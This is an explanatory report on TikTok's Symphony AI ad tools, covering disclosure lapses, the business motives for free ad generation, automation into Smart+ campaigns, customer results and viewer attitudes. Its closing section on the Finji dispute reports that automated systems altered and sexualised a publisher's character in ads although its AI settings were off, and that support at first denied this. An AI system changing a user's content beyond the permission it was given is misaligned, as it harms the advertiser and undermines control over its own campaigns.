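The evidence on compliance consists of individual cases, which can't show how often advertisers break the rules. The best-documented ones come from The Verge. In 2026, one of its reporters kept seeing TikTok ads for Samsung's Galaxy S26 Ultra phone that were AI-generated but had no disclosure. Samsung clearly knew how the campaign had been made. AIChief's *TikTok's AI ad policy is broken*, which retells the report, notes that the corresponding videos on YouTube did have AI disclosures, in text that viewers had to expand. (That placement would probably fail the EU's test for a clear label as well.)

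Samsung didn't respond to The Verge. TikTok pointed to its labelling rules and its C2PA partnership, but declined to explain on the record why Samsung's ads had run without labels. The reporter had also seen unlabelled ads from Cazoo, a British used-car retailer, and later found that they carried a disclosure. That suggests the system can correct a mistake, but some people had already seen the ads without a label.

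There is no evidence that either company used Symphony, so these cases don't count against its automatic labels, but they show how much TikTok depends on advertisers to declare what they made with other tools. Content Credentials can help only if the other tool attached them and nobody removed them before the upload. A reset toggle or a Spark ad could also leave an ad unlabelled without any intent to deceive, but neither company has said what went wrong. It is also troubling that TikTok's review missed ads from one of the world's largest advertisers when a reporter could identify the campaign as AI-generated by watching it and checking YouTube.

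The New York Times found Symphony avatar ads running outside TikTok without Symphony's label. These ads broke TikTok's terms in two ways, because the terms require the label and restrict where the ads can run. But TikTok has little control over where a video goes once an advertiser has downloaded it. The Times's report doesn't establish whether the advertisers cropped the labels out or the files never had them. In mid-2025, TikTok still promised labels only for output that met its policy test, though a talking avatar would easily have met it.

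Since August 2026, the advertiser's duty under Article 50 has applied on every platform, so an unlabelled avatar ad aimed at viewers in Spain could violate it on YouTube as well as on TikTok. A regulator would first have to establish that the video was AI-generated. If the label and metadata were gone, the regulator would probably need TikTok's help to check for the watermark.

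## What does TikTok gain from Symphony, and how much control do advertisers keep?

TikTok sells advertising space, which is of little use to a business without a video. Symphony lets such a business make one and replace it cheaply once viewers tire of it. This should bring more ad spending to the platform, which probably explains why TikTok made the main tool free. TikTok has since moved some of the ad generation out of the studio and into the campaigns themselves, where advertisers make fewer of the decisions.

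### Why TikTok gives ads away

When Creative Studio opened, Digiday quoted two outside analysts on TikTok's motives. Matthew Bailey of Omdia said video costs more to produce than other advertising, and many small businesses lack the money or knowledge for it. Jamie MacEwan of Enders Analysis pointed to competition from Google and Meta. Small advertisers already manage spending on both with tiny marketing teams, and both companies keep improving their tools for making short videos. These advertisers also want quick returns, so MacEwan thought lower production costs might let them bid more for clicks and impressions.

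Suppose the water-bottle company has $1,000 for a month's advertising and would have paid a freelancer $400 for a video. If Symphony makes the video for free, the company can spend the whole $1,000 on ad placement, and TikTok collects the $400 the freelancer would have earned.

TikTok also wants advertisers to change their ads often. In 2025 it recommended that campaigns aimed at immediate sales use five to seven ads and refresh them at least once a week. It said this raised return on ad spend (sales revenue divided by advertising cost) 1.5 times. If refreshing means replacing five ads every week, a business would need 260 new ads a year, far more than most small companies could film. Adrienne Lahens, TikTok's global head of content strategy and operations, told Digiday that the goal was for advertisers to "never run out of content".

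The 1.5 figure comes from TikTok's own analysis of campaigns for consumer packaged goods in 2021 and 2022. It is some evidence that changing ads often helps, though brands that do so may also have bigger budgets and better marketing teams. Because the campaigns ran before Symphony existed, the figure can't show that AI-generated replacements work as well as filmed ones. TikTok doesn't appear to have published an estimate of how much extra spending Symphony has brought in.

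### What is still free

In June 2025, TikTok still described Creative Studio's tools as free, and a year later it was offering the studio to anyone logged in with a business account. TikTok restricts the newer features, offering Seedance 2.5 only to selected paying advertisers and Symphony Agent only to accounts that spend enough on ads.

Advertisers pay no subscription for the agent, but they have to keep buying ads to use it. This lets TikTok reserve the costly tools for customers who are already profitable. TikTok could more easily afford to give everyone the 2024 version of the studio, which arranged stock clips and product photographs, because that takes much less computing power than generating 30 seconds of video.

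The "AI usage tokens" that Hutchinson reported in November 2026 suggest the same conclusion. How free Symphony remains for a small business will depend on how many tokens an ad uses and whether advertisers have to buy them.

### From the studio to automated campaigns

Advertisers who make a video in Creative Studio have to export it before they can run it as an ad. TikTok has been bringing ad creation and placement together since October 2024, when it launched Smart+, a campaign type that automates much of ad placement. PPC Land (2026) reports that Smart+ used Symphony from the start to select or create the ad most likely to perform well. In January 2025, TikTok added automated soundtracks and voice cloning to the video editor inside TikTok Ads Manager. A year later it added Symphony Automation to Smart+, along with previews and a feature that selects ads automatically.

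PPC Land places Smart+ with Symphony Automation at the fully automated end of the range, where the system both generates the ads and decides which to use. Finished ads can go into a live campaign without a separate export and upload, which saves time but removes the point at which somebody had to look at the video. Symphony Agent's Auto Mode similarly skips the reviews between the brief and the finished ad.

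In 2024, Digiday called Smart+ a "black box" and asked Lahens how much advertisers had to take on trust. Lahens replied that control hadn't been a problem, because the studio worked only from material that advertisers supplied or TikTok had licensed. That was a fair answer at the time, but it is weaker now that Seedance can invent footage, because a model can start from an approved photograph and still produce an image the advertiser would not have approved.

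TikTok automated more of its ad buying in 2026. By July it had opened its ad platform to AI agents from other companies and was adding a marketplace for their products, according to MediaPost's *TikTok Launches Agentic Marketplace For Ad Partners* (2026). In October it offered US advertisers a way to extend their campaigns to hundreds of thousands of third-party apps, MediaPost's *TikTok Brings Agentic Updates, Third-Party Ad Network To Brands* (2026) reported. The terms for Symphony's avatars restricted avatar ads to TikTok-branded platforms in 2025, so TikTok would have to keep those ads out of the wider network or change the terms.

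### Symphony in other companies' software

TikTok has also put Symphony into programs that marketers already use. The first large partners were Adobe and WPP. According to The Keyword's *TikTok expands Symphony AI suite with a new image-to-video feature*, Adobe Express users can animate a still image without leaving the program, while WPP's staff get dubbing, avatars and tools for generating and remixing videos. To use an Adobe Express video in a campaign, the user makes a vertical video of five to sixty seconds, exports it as a link, and uses the link to import it into TikTok's system, according to Adobe's *Create TikTok videos and share them to TikTok Ads Manager*.

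In June 2026, TikTok announced an integration with Dentsu, the Japanese advertising group, at the Cannes Lions festival, according to MediaPost's *TikTok Unveils AI Ad Agent, Dentsu Integration, Custom Creator Networks* (2026). WPP and Dentsu manage advertising for large brands, which can already afford to make videos. Symphony probably appeals to these customers more because it can produce many versions of a video, in several languages, than because it reduces the cost of the first one.

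TikTok's rivals are building similar tools. Google's Asset Studio, updated in May 2026, generates videos and sends them straight into campaigns on Search, YouTube, Shopping and Google's display network. PPC Land reports that Google presented this as its advantage over Creative Studio. TikTok can also send ads directly into campaigns, but it has no general web search engine like Google's to run them on.

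### Who runs the American business

In January 2026, a new joint venture led by Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX took charge of TikTok's US user data, recommendation algorithm and content moderation. ByteDance kept just under 20% of the venture. When TikTok announced the deal, it said that advertising, e-commerce and marketing would stay with the US companies of its global business, which ByteDance controls. Under that arrangement, an American business that runs a Symphony ad is still a customer of the ByteDance-controlled business, although the joint venture has authority over moderation.

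ByteDance also supplies Seedance, a model that competes with Google's, and Symphony gives ByteDance a large group of business customers for it. Tubefilter notes that the company has spent years trying out AI products by adding them to TikTok.

### Do Symphony's ads sell more?

TikTok's June 2025 introduction to Creative Studio gave results for three customers. The measures included cost per lead, which is the advertising cost of each potential customer who responds, and cost per acquisition, which is the cost of each sale or other completed action.

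| Customer | What it used | Reported result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vodafone, premium segment | Stock avatars | 45% lower cost per lead | Branded ads on other channels |
| Vodafone, mass segment | Stock avatars | 24% lower cost per lead | Branded ads on TikTok |
| Vodafone, mass segment | Stock avatars | 4% lower cost per lead | Creators' ads on other channels |
| VOGGSMEDIA | Dubbing from English into Spanish | Twice the conversions, 50% lower cost per acquisition | Not stated |
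| Meoky | Videos made from product links | 1.8 times the purchases, 13% higher return on ad spend | Not stated |

Vodafone's largest saving comes from comparing avatar ads on TikTok with different ads on other channels, so TikTok's prices or audience could account for all of it. The 24% figure is more informative because both sets of ads ran on TikTok, but an agency had tailored the avatars to Vodafone's image and voice, which may explain some of the difference. The difference shrank to 4% when avatars were compared with human creators, again across different channels. TikTok gave no comparison of avatars with creators on TikTok itself, which would be the most useful one for an advertiser deciding whether to hire a creator.

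VOGGSMEDIA is a German marketing agency and, according to Digiday, a TikTok partner. Its two results are probably the same result measured in two ways, because doubling conversions on a fixed budget halves the cost of each. The agency had also taken its best English material to a new audience, Spanish speakers. Dubbing made that cheap, but a human translator might have brought in the same customers.

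The figures for Meoky, an American drinkware brand, suggest that it bought much more advertising. If purchases rose to 1.8 times their previous level and return on ad spend rose by only 13%, Meoky's ad spending must have grown by about 59%, assuming the average order stayed the same size. Much of the growth in sales would then have come from a larger budget. Meoky still benefited, since each advertising dollar brought in more sales than before. TikTok gained the extra ad spending, which would justify giving the software away.

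TikTok didn't publish sample sizes, dates or test methods for any of the three, and it presumably picked customers who were happy with the results. A proper test would randomly assign similar viewers to see either an avatar or a human presenter, with both ads running at the same time and on the same budget. The unfavorable evidence is also weak. In April 2024, The Information reported that the virtual influencers TikTok was then testing had sold less than human ones, but these were prototypes, two years older than the current tools, so the finding may no longer hold.

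For a more recent survey paid for by TikTok, the research company WARC questioned 400 marketers in the UK, the US, Australia and Brazil in May 2026. PPC Land reports that only 45% said AI had improved the quality of their work, though they weren't rating Symphony in particular. *TikTok report explores creative AI optimization for brands* (Hutchinson, 2026) says the study found that relevance matters more than volume, and quotes Andy Yang, TikTok's head of creative and brand ads: "The brands winning today are not the ones generating the most content." This seems at odds with a product that offers advertisers new videos every day, although a business could use it to test a few good ideas instead of publishing everything.

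### What viewers think

Advertisers seem to overestimate how much younger consumers like AI-generated ads. In Interactive Advertising Bureau research published in January 2026, 82% of advertising executives believed that Gen Z and millennial consumers felt positively about such ads, but only 45% of those consumers did. According to PPC Land, the gap had grown from 32 percentage points in 2024 to 37. The trade body's survey measured attitudes, and people may buy from ads they say they dislike. The gap still gives advertisers a reason to test an avatar before replacing a human presenter with one, especially since TikTok requires a label on avatar ads.

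The AI label might put viewers off. PPC Land cites a July 2025 study by Raptive, a company that sells advertising for online publishers, in which readers' trust halved when they saw a disclosure that content was made with AI. Viewers scrolling past a 15-second ad may react less strongly than people reading an article. TikTok's own trust figure, 58%, measured trust in human creators, not avatars.

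404 Media pointed out that TikTok announced its AI avatars a week after the US Federal Trade Commission warned companies against using AI to form personal attachments with consumers. TikTok was promising brands "real and native connections". The warning didn't prohibit avatar ads, and it fits a chatbot that talks to someone every day much better than a stock avatar that reads one script. It would apply more closely if a brand used the same avatar for months and encouraged viewers to think of it as a friend.

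### The Finji dispute

In February 2026 Finji, a small independent publisher known for the games *Night in the Woods* and *Tunic*, accused TikTok of changing its ads without permission. Followers had begun commenting on ads that Finji didn't recognise. Most of the public information comes from the games site IGN, which saw screenshots and some of Finji's correspondence with TikTok.

The strange ads were slideshows that appeared under Finji's account. One showed June, the heroine of its forthcoming game *Usual June*, in a bikini bottom and over-the-knee boots, with very large hips and thighs. June doesn't look like this in the game. She is a Black woman, and Kotaku noted that the changes played into racist stereotypes. Finji couldn't view or edit these versions, so on 5 February its chief executive, Rebekah Saltsman, asked people on Bluesky to send her screenshots of any ads that looked "UN-Finji-like".

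Saltsman said Finji had AI "turned all the way off". Engadget's *Tunic publisher claims TikTok ran 'racist, sexist' AI ads* describes the two settings involved. Smart Creative uses generative AI to make variations of an ad and shows the more successful ones more often, while Automate Creative adjusts elements such as music and picture quality. Saltsman showed IGN evidence that both were off, and a TikTok support agent confirmed this for the ad in question.

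TikTok changed its account over the following days. Support first said it had found no evidence of AI-generated material or slideshows, even though Finji had sent a screenshot. It also suggested that Finji had uploaded the image itself. Support then said it was "no longer disputing whether this occurred" and acknowledged that the case involved unauthorised use of AI and the sexualisation of Finji's characters.

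On 10 February, TikTok support said the campaign had used a "catalog ads format", part of an initiative to combine video with image carousels, according to Outlook Respawn's *Finji Alleges TikTok Ran Racist GenAI Ads Without Consent* (2026). Support claimed the format could raise return on ad spend 1.4 times. Finji had apparently joined the initiative without knowing. TikTok offered to request that Finji be added to a list of excluded advertisers, but didn't guarantee approval. This didn't explain why June's body had changed. Saltsman wanted an apology and changes to the system, but had received neither when IGN published its report. TikTok declined to comment to IGN.

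Nobody has established that Symphony made the image. Its name doesn't appear in the news reports or in the TikTok replies that IGN published. TikTok had added Symphony Automation to Smart+ only a month earlier, which makes a connection plausible, but there is no public evidence that Finji's campaign used either. The OECD's *Finji Accuses TikTok of Unauthorized, Harmful AI-Generated Ads* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, is an AI-written summary of the news coverage and adds no evidence.

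Whichever system produced the picture, Finji had turned off the two settings it knew about, but a third feature still changed its ads. An advertiser making the same slideshow in Creative Studio would have seen June's altered body before exporting it, but Finji learned about it from its customers. It ended the affected campaigns because it saw no other way to stop the ads.
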